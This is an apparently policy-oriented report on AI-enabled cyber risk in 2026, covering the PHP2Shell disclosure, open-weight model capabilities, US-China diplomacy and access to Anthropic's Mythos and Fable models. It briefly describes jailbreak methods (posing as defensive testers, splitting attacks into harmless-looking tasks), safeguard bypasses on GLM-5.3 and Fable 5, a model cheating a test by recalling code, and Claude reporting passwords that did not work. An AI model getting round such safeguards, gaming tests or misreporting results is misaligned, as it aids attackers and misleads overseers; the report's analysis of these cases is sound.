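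The patch came 71 days after the August report. The people who knew kept the flaws secret for almost all of that time, and the large web hosts received the fix in advance. The flaws' catalog numbers began to circulate online on the afternoon of 20 October. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and that copies spread after it deleted the original. The Foundation brought the release forward by a day. It also accused Chainguard, a company that had received the patch early, of publishing software containing the fix before the agreed time, which let attackers study it while most users were still waiting. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's questions.

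Governments took websites offline while they waited for a patch for critical PHP flaws. The Netherlands shut down DigiD, the login that citizens use for public services, and the website of its own cyber agency. Xinhua's *Critical PHP flaws prompt shutdowns of government websites across Europe* (2026) reported that Finland suspended online government services. The Brussels Times' *Major websites go offline as critical PHP vulnerability triggers security fears* (2026) listed a hospital in Antwerp and the Dutch coastguard among those affected, though only their websites were involved. The notices on the affected sites described the closures as maintenance and did not mention PHP.

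The closures interrupted more public services than any known attack on the flaws did. A Dutch newspaper reported that other countries acted less drastically, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (2026). By December, Irei was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the profession had overreacted. With hindsight, some of the closures were probably unnecessary. But on the morning of 21 October, officials knew that a demonstration had leaked and that a patch was due within hours, and closing a website for an afternoon was a modest precaution.

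Amazon's honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks, recorded an attempt to exploit the flaw on 17 October, four days before the patch, and several more in the hours before its release. Amazon could not say how the first attacker had learned of the flaw, or whether any of the attempts would have worked on a real system. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported mass activity soon after the patches came out, but by late October the main confirmed success was against a honeypot run by a researcher at the AI company Perplexity. The analyst Sanabria had not yet seen evidence of a single breach and believed that all the publicly available exploits were broken.

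The flaws were very hard to exploit on busy servers. Tsai quotes an explanation that the attacker has to hit the same slot in the server twice, while every other visitor's request changes the order of the slots. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, credited partly the secrecy and partly luck. That seems fair, because the secrecy lasted long enough for the big hosts to prepare, but the last day's leaks could have been disastrous for everyone else if the exploit had been easy.

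Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch, which would leave them open to attack indefinitely. An analysis that Greig cites counted 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them ran versions that no longer receive regular updates, and only 85,000 ran the latest releases available before the emergency patches. The count does not show how many were actually open to attack. Even those who patched in October had more to do a month later, when *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a related flaw.

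For power and water companies, forgotten copies of PHP may matter more than the websites. Sanabria says old routers, storage devices and other equipment controlled through a browser often contain PHP. He considers these devices low risk as long as outsiders cannot reach them. The security company Huntress advised organizations to list every copy of PHP, including those inside products they had bought, which is difficult for a small utility.

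### What attackers have achieved with AI

On 25 October researchers at the company Dream found traces of what appeared to be a Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that had taken full control of 25 servers, some in an environment affiliated with the US government. The attacker had combined PHP2Shell with a second exploit that turned limited access into administrator rights. Dream's account, which Tsai quotes, is the clearest report of real damage from the PHP flaws. It also shows that somebody had a working exploit within days of the patch, while the public ones were failing. Who the attacker was and how much a model helped remain uncertain, because investigators usually have to infer both from leftover files.

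Anthropic described two earlier campaigns that used its Claude models. In August 2025 it reported that a criminal had stolen data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers and emergency services, and had threatened to publish it unless they paid. That November it reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had targeted about thirty organizations, including banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Claude carried out most of the operation, but some of the passwords it reported obtaining did not work.

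In these cases the attackers got data, money or control of servers, and none of the accounts describes a power cut or a stopped pump. Data theft from a hospital is serious, but the hospital can still treat patients. Attackers are also turning to operational technology. Infosecurity Magazine reported in 2026 that operators had been warned of AI-driven attacks on Siemens industrial controllers. To do physical damage through such a controller, an attacker has to understand the plant as well as the software, including what happens when a valve closes and which safety device will react.

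### The outages of November 2026

Three weeks after the PHP emergency, a series of failures described in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) made many people suspect an attack or an out-of-control AI system. Microsoft's email and office services failed around the world on 11 November. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase had payment delays on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the NSA had outages the next day.

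The organizations attributed the outages to ordinary technical faults. Microsoft traced its failure partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install in the summer, and said that neither AI nor agents were the cause. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The Trump administration said that there was "zero" indication of an attack or of a link between the outages. Nobody has produced evidence against these accounts. The organizations have an interest in what people believe about the cause, but blaming their own bugs does not flatter them. Attackers breached an unclassified CIA system in a separate event, which the Associated Press reported later in the month, and nobody has publicly tied that breach to AI.

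Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said the NSA's outage happened because some systems failed to come back up after the patching that followed the PHP alert. The agency itself mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance. If Clayton was right, AI helped to find a flaw, the flaw led to an urgent patch, and the patch took down an internal network for classified communications at one of the best-staffed cyber agencies in the world. A water utility may hesitate to patch its pump controls because it fears a similar failure.

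### Why finance is different

A bank usually has resources that a small water utility lacks, such as a security team, spare systems and the money to test a patch before installing it. But banks depend on one another to complete payments the same day. A town can use the water in its tank for several hours, while a company that has not received a payment by the afternoon may be unable to make its own. A bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed transactions for its customers and for other people sending them money, and it unsettled the rest of the financial system until the bank fixed it.

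Financial regulators began guarding against software flaws before the AI model Mythos Preview existed. Since 2014, the Bank of England has had testers imitate real attackers against major banks. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to report major technology incidents, test their defenses and keep a register of their technology suppliers. It also lets European supervisors oversee the most important suppliers directly, including cloud companies. These rules address the problem that Mythos Preview made worse. With the registers, which have no equivalent at most waterworks, supervisors can see which banks share a flawed component.

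But the rules can't make a patch appear sooner. A bank that needed the PHP fix in October had to wait like everyone else, unless its hosting company received the fix in advance.

### Do defenders have a temporary advantage?

On 27 August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published an open letter on AI and cyber defense. They warned of a "narrowing window" to act before AI-enabled attacks put critical public services at severe risk (Coker, 2026, *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing*). They listed hospitals and water treatment plants among the possible targets, and expected attacks to become far more widespread and sophisticated within months.

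OpenAI has also argued in its blueprint for cyber defenders that defenders have a temporary advantage, because AI companies can give trusted defenders their strongest models before attackers have anything as good. The defenders search widely used software for flaws, the software's makers fix them, and operators install the fixes. On this reasoning, the worst flaws will be gone from the most important systems by the time attackers get comparable models.

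The signatories would benefit if governments accepted this. Some of them sell the models and others sell security products, and the letter asked governments to pay for stronger defenses and give hospitals, water utilities and local authorities access to defensive AI. It also asked the AI companies to provide access responsibly and help customers use it. None of the requests Coker lists would slow the release of more capable models. A company that profits from both the threat and the defenses against it is a poor judge of how much governments should spend on those defenses, though the warning could still be right, and the companies may well know more than anyone else about what the next models can do.

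The PHP case is a good test of the argument, and it supports the first half. Defenders had a working attack 67 days before the first attempt Amazon recorded. They used the time to write a difficult patch and get it to the largest hosts, so millions of websites were safe almost at once.

Finding flaws is now faster than fixing them. Since July, the PHP security team has published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps sort the reports, but the PHP Foundation says that a person works on every patch. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is not quite as good at fixing bugs as at exploiting them. Whittaker points out that projects like PHP are short of money while the large companies that use them contribute little.

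Larger makers can keep up better. According to Goldstein, Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in November alone, and Apple fixed more than 300 in a single release in October. The burden then shifts to operators, who have to install all the fixes. Attackers also have more patches to study, and Google reported in November that attackers were using AI to analyze security patches and exploit the flaws they found.

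The advantage is therefore real for cloud services and large web hosts, which can install a fix within a day, but it is doubtful for a utility that needs three months. A model that finds more flaws would not help the utility much by itself. The utility would probably gain more from a technician who can install patches, a spare controller to test them on, and a remote-access program that strangers on the internet cannot reach.

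## Why governments treat these models as a matter between states

A national government can pay for a technician, a spare controller and a safer remote-access program without asking any other country. The case for also raising AI models at summits is scattered across agency statements, interviews and essays. It has four premises:

1. Cyber-capable models can endanger critical infrastructure.
2. The harm crosses borders, because countries run the same software.
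3. The capability will soon reach rival states and criminals.
4. No government can deal with this alone.

People who accept most of the premises of the case for diplomacy have drawn other conclusions. In April 2026 Goldstein expected greater danger to infrastructure everywhere, doubted that anyone could contain the capability, and foresaw a "furious global competition for scarce AI security resources." He looked to the AI industry for a remedy. Booz Allen, a consultancy that does much of its work for the US government, starts from similar facts in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) and concludes that the United States must "create and sustain cyber overmatch." The case for diplomacy therefore also depends on whether governments can achieve something together that they can't achieve separately.

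### Danger that crosses borders

The first premise is true if "can endanger" means "pose a risk to." By December the strongest models could break into a fairly well-defended test network, and they find flaws in the kinds of software that hospitals and utilities use. There is no public account of an attacker using a model to cut off power or water. Governments don't have to wait for such an attack before they act, but for now they are responding to a predicted danger.

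An exploit that works on a server in Rotterdam will also work on one in Jakarta if both run the same version of the software with similar settings. The Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, said in August that its model GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). The projects included operating systems and browser engines, and some of the flaws were about forty years old. These are Zhipu's own figures. If a Chinese company finds a flaw in a widely used browser engine, American and European computers that run the engine have the flaw too, and their owners depend on the company to report it.

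An attack can also spread further than the attacker intended. In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid a destructive program, NotPetya, in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It also disabled computers at the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drugmaker Merck. AI played no part in the attack, which spread through shared software and connected networks. A model that makes exploits easier to develop adds to a danger that was already international.

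The premise is weaker for operational technology. Two water utilities in different countries may own the same Siemens controller, but a command that drains a tank in one town may do nothing in the other because its pipes and safety devices are different. An attacker could reuse the exploit to get in but would have to study the second plant separately.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

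If Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies with cyber-capable models, other governments could negotiate with the US government, which would deal with the two companies. Open-weight models rule that out, so the third premise depends largely on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The estimate uses the group's Cyber ECI, which puts results from many security tests on a single scale. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160. The closed models nearest to it were GPT-5.4, released in March with a score of 157, and GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, released in April with scores of 162 and 165 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best closed models therefore passed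 GLM-5.3's level in March or April, six to seven months before the comparison. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had reached 171.

Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. When Epoch AI introduced the index in June, only one of its tests focused on defense, and many results came from the AI developers' own publications. The index mainly measures exploit-writing, so it is less reliable for judging how far the open-weight models trail in other skills.

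The size of the gap also depends on which dates are used. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and released the weights after about two weeks of testing with selected security companies. The gap is closer to five months if it is counted to the release of the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, counts from one model's release to the other's and puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's slightly higher figure therefore doesn't show that the closed models pulled further ahead over the summer.

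| Comparison | Open-weight model | Closed models at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | 4 months |
| AISI, 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 (August) | Between GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | 6–7 months, counted to October |

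AISI trusts its results on the short tasks more than those on the simulated networks because it has many more short tasks. It thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. An attacker might well make that effort, and the models are cheap to run. One attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

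The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each requiring a series of dependent steps. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, and refused none. In a separate test, the model had to find flaws that the researchers had planted in open-source programs. It had apparently seen much of that code in training, and recalled code contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot a planted change by comparison, but this wouldn't help it find a flaw that had always been there. Irregular has also seen closed models use recalled code this way, so the problem affects their scores too.

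Anthropic sees GLM-5.3 as the development it warned about in April. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple tricks got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards switched on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in this comparison. The difference may also matter less than it appears, because people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards however strong they are, as the American testing institute CAISI pointed out in its July assessment of GLM-5.2.

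Zhipu delayed releasing the model's weights by two weeks as a precaution. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company then released them under the MIT license, which allows almost any use. Two weeks is enough for a cloud company to install some patches, but not for a water utility that needs three months.

The third premise only requires followers to reach the level that alarmed governments in April, and by the autumn the Chinese model GLM-5.3 was close to it. Pukar Hamal, who runs the company SecurityPal AI, told Axios (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026) that China lacks the advanced chips and the data to build a competitive frontier model. He may be right about who will lead, but the premise can hold even if China stays behind.

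In October 2026, China drafted its own export controls on AI, which could give Beijing more say over what Chinese companies release next. Such controls can do little about models people have already downloaded.

### Espionage with commercial models

State-linked hackers were using AI before open-weight models caught up. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its model Claude, and in November it made the campaign public and attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state. The operators told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security company, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points in each intrusion. The operators relied mostly on ordinary, freely available hacking tools. The attribution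 to China rests on Anthropic's word, since the company published little that outsiders could use to check it.

Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes further operations by suspected state-sponsored groups between December 2025 and August 2026. The groups used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none of the cyber cases involved a Mythos-class model. Anthropic thinks commentators worry too much about AI's ability to write exploits in bulk, and that the larger risk is that attackers can carry out every stage of an operation faster, against more targets and with fewer people. The report supports the third premise in one way, because rival states are already getting useful help from AI, but it also suggests that keeping Mythos-class models from them would prevent only part of the harm.

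Anthropic could close these accounts because the attackers were using its computers, but attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines don't need an account. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) cited researchers at the company Dream who said someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Booz Allen describes suspected Chinese actors using autonomous tools against several government bodies in an unnamed Asian country that month, probably in the same campaign. An open-source agent can run on a closed model, so the attackers may not have used open weights.

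Nearly all of this evidence concerns China, partly because American and Israeli companies collected it. Western intelligence services had access to some of the strongest models before anyone else outside the companies that built them, and they don't publish how they use the models.

### What the Five Eyes agencies predicted and asked for

The joint statement of 22 June comes closest to an official version of the argument. The leaders of the Five Eyes cyber agencies said they expected frontier models to exceed what the industry foresaw and to transform both attack and defense within months. They also expected new zero-days to emerge and wrote that "breaches will occur." Catriona Robinson, who heads New Zealand's NCSC, gave a more concrete forecast the next day, telling organizations to prepare for significantly more vulnerabilities and incidents and for the resulting disruption to business.

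The agencies gave little evidence for any of this. They wrote that AI makes attacks easier for malicious actors, that it shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, and that adversaries are already using it. The text NSA published contains no figures, test results or cases. The agencies see classified reporting and could draw on AISI's published tests, so they probably had good reasons, but readers have to take the forecast on trust. The forecast is also hard to check because the agencies did not say which industry expectations they meant. AISI's later results on Zero Energy are consistent with the part about speed.

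They made five practical requests:

- Disconnect systems that don't need outside access.
- Install patches faster.
- Deal with software that no longer gets support.
- Tighten control over who can log in to critical systems.
- Rehearse the response to a breach.

They also urged organizations to use AI in their own defense, and admitted that the five actions "are not new." They addressed all of this to executives, boards and software vendors. The statement contains no requests to other governments and does not mention negotiations, export controls or limits on the release of models. It supports the first and third premises, and its advice is almost entirely domestic.

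Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* concluded that the agencies believed nobody could keep these capabilities out of the wrong hands any longer. That is a reasonable inference from their advice to prepare for breaches, but the agencies did not say so, and they may have left the question of containment to their political leaders.

### What one government can and cannot do

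The fourth premise makes two claims, one about stopping the spread of the capability and one about protecting infrastructure. The first is true. The US government can order Anthropic to turn away a customer, but it cannot make Zhipu keep its weights private. The Chinese government could do that, but it cannot control what OpenAI sells. Neither government can recall a model that people around the world have already copied.

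A government can only partly protect its country from these models on its own. It can fund small utilities, set deadlines for patches and order operators to take pump controls off the internet, but it can't write the patch for a foreign company's product. A small country may also need a foreign company's permission to use the best models for finding flaws. New Zealand's NCSC said in June that it was accessing frontier models and working with their providers. A provider or its home government could presumably stop this. *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Graeme Stewart of Check Point, who said the threat "goes well beyond the means of a single country" and called for a global coalition. His company sells security products, though, and the most ambitious example he gave of the coalition's work was a guide to best practice.

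Diplomacy can do nothing about the weights of GLM-5.3, but it could affect the next release. If the United States and China both tested strong models before publication, neither would have to fear that its caution gave the other a lead. The two governments could also tell each other about flaws in software that both their power grids use. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society argued for something like this in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum that Stanford University's DigiChina project held after the May summit, suggesting that Washington at least consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of AI.

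Intelligence services would probably resist helping a rival state fix software flaws. If the NSA helps China fix a flaw, it can no longer use that flaw to spy on China, and Chinese services face the same choice. An emergency warning channel requires less of both sides, which may be why the two governments agreed on one first.

### How Washington came to its view

The Trump administration responded to Mythos with meetings, including some with Anthropic and with large banks, an obvious place to start because they depend so much on one another. The White House also set up voluntary reviews of certain closed models. The reviews reportedly don't cover open-weight models, which matter most to the third premise. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.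 It would be hard to get a Chinese company to join a voluntary American review, and even harder to do anything about its model afterwards.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side of the AI talks with China, came to argue for resilience. *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* (The News International, 2026) summarizes an October interview with Axios in which he favored slowing down increasingly powerful models and wanted the United States to put more effort into protecting crucial systems instead of concentrating on making models stronger. The Five Eyes agencies had asked companies for something similar in June.

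President Trump has put more weight on the competition. In July, when he confirmed that he and Xi would discuss AI in September, he said, "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win," according to Asia Times. The two positions are hard to reconcile, because a government that believes the leading country takes everything has little reason to slow its own companies, and a rival that hears this will doubt any proposal for joint restraint.

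### How Beijing came to its view

China's first official response to Mythos was skeptical. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society wrote in the DigiChina forum that Beijing saw the model's reported abilities as American hype, or as a pretext for cutting off Chinese users. By the May summit, she thought, Beijing worried instead that American companies would build powerful cyber tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telecom networks, infrastructure and logistics exposed. Like the water utility in the earlier example, Chinese companies used software that others could search with a better model than they had.

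Lee is an outside analyst and cites no Chinese official, but her account helps explain what China did next. China had an interest in talking about misuse, escalation and crisis communication, but not in an agreement that would restrain its own companies. Lee also noted that Beijing sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, and she expected it to write rules while speeding up deployment.

The suspicion persisted. In late July a commentary in *Global Times*, a newspaper under the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, argued that Chinese models had become strong enough to alarm the leading American companies, and that "the United States' panic makes sense." Asia Times quotes the columnist Chen Xia, who expected the September talks to produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and regarded the American interest in them as a maneuver before the midterm elections. State media and columnists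 don't necessarily reflect what officials say in private, but a complete change of mind in Beijing would probably have appeared in the press by then. It seems more likely that Chinese officials came to believe in the danger but still distrusted the Americans who warned them about it.

Bessent, who had discussed AI safety with Vice Premier He Lifeng before Xi's visit, gave a different explanation in October. He said of the Chinese, "I think that they didn't realize how powerful their open source models are." On this account, Beijing was worried about the models its own companies had released as well as about Mythos. China drafted its export controls on AI in the same month, which is consistent with his explanation. But Bessent was promoting an arrangement with China at the time, so he had a reason to present the Chinese as persuaded. The News International reports a separate Chinese concern.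 China's spy chief had warned that AI could threaten political and ideological stability.

The dispute over Kimi, Moonshot AI's model, began with an accusation of copying. On 21 July Bessent said the administration was finding evidence that Chinese companies had built their models on American ones. Asia Times also carried a report that Washington might punish Moonshot for distilling Anthropic's Fable model, which means training its own model on Fable's answers. Anthropic's September threat report partly supports the accusation. Its only case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model was one of illicit distillation, and ITmedia NEWS's *Anthropic、AI悪用レポートを公開* (2026) says the report documents organized distillation by Chinese AI companies.

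Copying a model does not necessarily transfer its attack skill, however. Anthropic can see what a customer asked and what Claude answered, but not how another company used the answers in training. In the July tests by the British and American institutes, Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at writing exploits, so if Moonshot did copy Fable, it did not gain most of Fable's skill at this. The episode is better evidence for an American commercial grievance than for the idea that China has suddenly recognized the danger.

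### Objections to more diplomacy

States already have rules that seem to cover these models. One of the 11 norms agreed in 2015 asks them not to damage one another's critical infrastructure, and a government that attacks a hospital with an exploit violates that norm whether a person or an AI wrote the exploit. Another asks states to try to prevent the spread of malicious software tools. On this view, diplomats should enforce these norms rather than negotiate new ones just because the tools have improved.

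This argument is right about attacks by states, which can be condemned without a new rule. It is less convincing about the spread of models, because a general-purpose model that also writes tax software isn't obviously a "malicious" tool, and the people who negotiated the norm in 2015 were not thinking of a company that publishes such a model. The UN process is also slow. A body with one plenary session a year would meet only once in the time it takes open-weight models to catch up with today's closed models, and by then the closed models would have advanced further.

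A more practical objection is that governments should spend their effort at home. The essay in Risky Business, which Lawfare also published, argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a Mythos-level model on a desktop computer. It calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and says governments should concentrate on securing their own and private systems. The Axios article on China's advances adds that researchers can already find many of the same flaws without a model like Mythos. Focusing on security at home is clearly the better advice for the water utility, which still has to install version 4.2 whatever states agree at a summit.

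But an operator can install a patch only after someone ships it, and attackers could use that delay. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a security fix in its public code before the update reaches users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A Finnish hospital that installed every update immediately would still have been open to attack until Mozilla, an American organization, released the fix. The objection is a strong reason to put domestic security first in the budget, but it doesn't show that governments would gain nothing from agreeing on how to handle patches, or on how long to hold back a strong model while operators catch up.

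Others think the alarm serves the people who raise it. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released Mythos's weights in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little had changed. After the PHP flaws and other serious disclosures in October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but he admitted to being "nervous about it" and conceded that "fine" understated the expense and turbulence ahead. He also made the good point that finding an exploit is one step among several, since the Firefox attack works only if the victim visits a website that the attacker has prepared.

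Anthropic and OpenAI benefit when governments worry about cheaper Chinese models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) put the cost of running GLM-5.2 at roughly half that of comparable American models. Chinese commentators who call the alarm a pretext can point to real American restrictions. But the evidence on what the models can do doesn't depend on Anthropic or OpenAI. AISI and Epoch AI sell no competing model, and Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of what it could do, despite having commercial reasons to present it as safe to download.

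Lambert's argument about the harm is stronger. Some people warned of disaster in April, but by the end of October the known damage was stolen data, compromised servers and a lot of overtime for security staff. This favors modest agreements, such as warning channels and coordinated patching, over broad controls that would also keep the models from defenders. It also gives governments a reason to publish more of their evidence, since Beijing can otherwise easily dismiss the next American warning as hype.

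## Access to the models as an issue among allies

Allied governments joined the United States in warning about models like Mythos and also wanted to use them. Through the spring of 2026 they negotiated mainly with Anthropic, which decided who got access. In June the US government took over part of that decision and cut off foreign users' access to the company's two newest models.

### What access means

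Access to a model can mean at least four things, and they give a country very different amounts of security.

| Degree of access | Example | What a country gains | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by a government institute | AISI and Mythos Preview | Knowledge of what attackers may soon be able to do | The developer or its government |
| Use by selected organizations | Project Glasswing | A list of flaws in their own software and networks | The developer or its government |
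| General sale | Fable 5 | Help with programming and routine security work | The developer or its government |
| Possession of the weights | GLM-5.3 | A model that runs on the country's own computers | Nobody outside the country |

AISI's tests gave Britain a good idea of what to expect from the model, but they did not check any British utility's pumps for vulnerabilities. That requires running the model on the utility's own systems.

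A model on general sale reaches the most people, but often in its least useful version. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block a good deal of harmless security work too. If a power company subscribes to Fable 5, the model may therefore refuse to look for vulnerabilities in the company's own network.

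A narrower kind of access has also existed since August. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos 5 in the background and give the customer only a result, such as a suggested patch. The customer cannot ask the model for an exploit. This is a sensible way to reach hospitals and small utilities, which mostly want the patch, but it makes them depend on both Anthropic and the company that sells the product.

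A country that has a model's weights can keep using the model after a dispute with the developer. But it needs its own computers and staff, and has to accept a model some months behind the best closed ones. It still depends on others for the next version.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing with eleven partners, all headquartered in the United States. They were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software received Mythos Preview, but Anthropic did not name them in its announcement.

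The partners agreed to use the model for defensive work and, as far as they could, to share what they learned. Once the free credits ran out, they would pay $25 for each million tokens they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

Countries with no partner in the program still benefited. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a Finnish hospital gets the patch too. But no American partner was likely to search for flaws in billing software that a Finnish company had written for three Finnish utilities, or to notice that one of the utilities had connected the software to its pump controls.

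*In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, lists the few foreign institutions that had access to the models, or were close to getting it, by early June. AISI had access, and the EU said that Anthropic had offered it access after talks. Anthropic had also reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. OpenAI had decided to give the European Commission access to its own restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Most other governments and central banks had no access, and Chatham House warned that they could come to depend on American companies for their security.

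Organizations spent those two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On 2 June the company announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, health care and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is a reasonable way to ration a scarce and dangerous tool, but it would exclude a single town's water utility and most national grid companies in small countries.

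Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the groups. The *Financial Times*, citing a person familiar with the matter, named 14 of the countries involved, all friendly to the United States. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* listed them as Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, India, Switzerland and seven members of the EU. Analytics Insight added that NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the South Korean company Samsung were reportedly taking part. The published list of countries is probably incomplete, but it does not include Britain or any country in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia.

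### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, it received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He told Anthropic to apply for a license before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the two models. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

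Export has a broad meaning in American law. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*, the controls cover sending a model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as a "deemed export." Anthropic therefore needed a license even for its own foreign employees.

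The letter gave two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown described in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach foreign military-intelligence services. That risk was also the stated reason for the order. According to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report carried by iTnews, Lutnick warned that the models could be diverted to such services in China, Russia or other countries of concern.

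He did not say what had created the risk. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had received no specific details but understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. The company later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

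Anthropic tested other models on the same flaws and found that several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify them. Every model it tried could write the demonstration. The company had an interest in that result. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration, by contrast, said Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously. Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic may have been right that the jailbreak was minor and still have handled the complaint badly.

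The order applied to foreigners, but Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models kept running. These seem to have included Mythos Preview, in which case foreign Glasswing partners could have gone back to that older model.

| Date | Government action | Customers with Mythos 5 | Customers with Fable 5 |
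|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | None | A small group of Glasswing partners | The public |
| 12 June | Requires a license for every foreign national | None | None |
| 26 June | Exempts a list of approved organizations | Approved US organizations | None |
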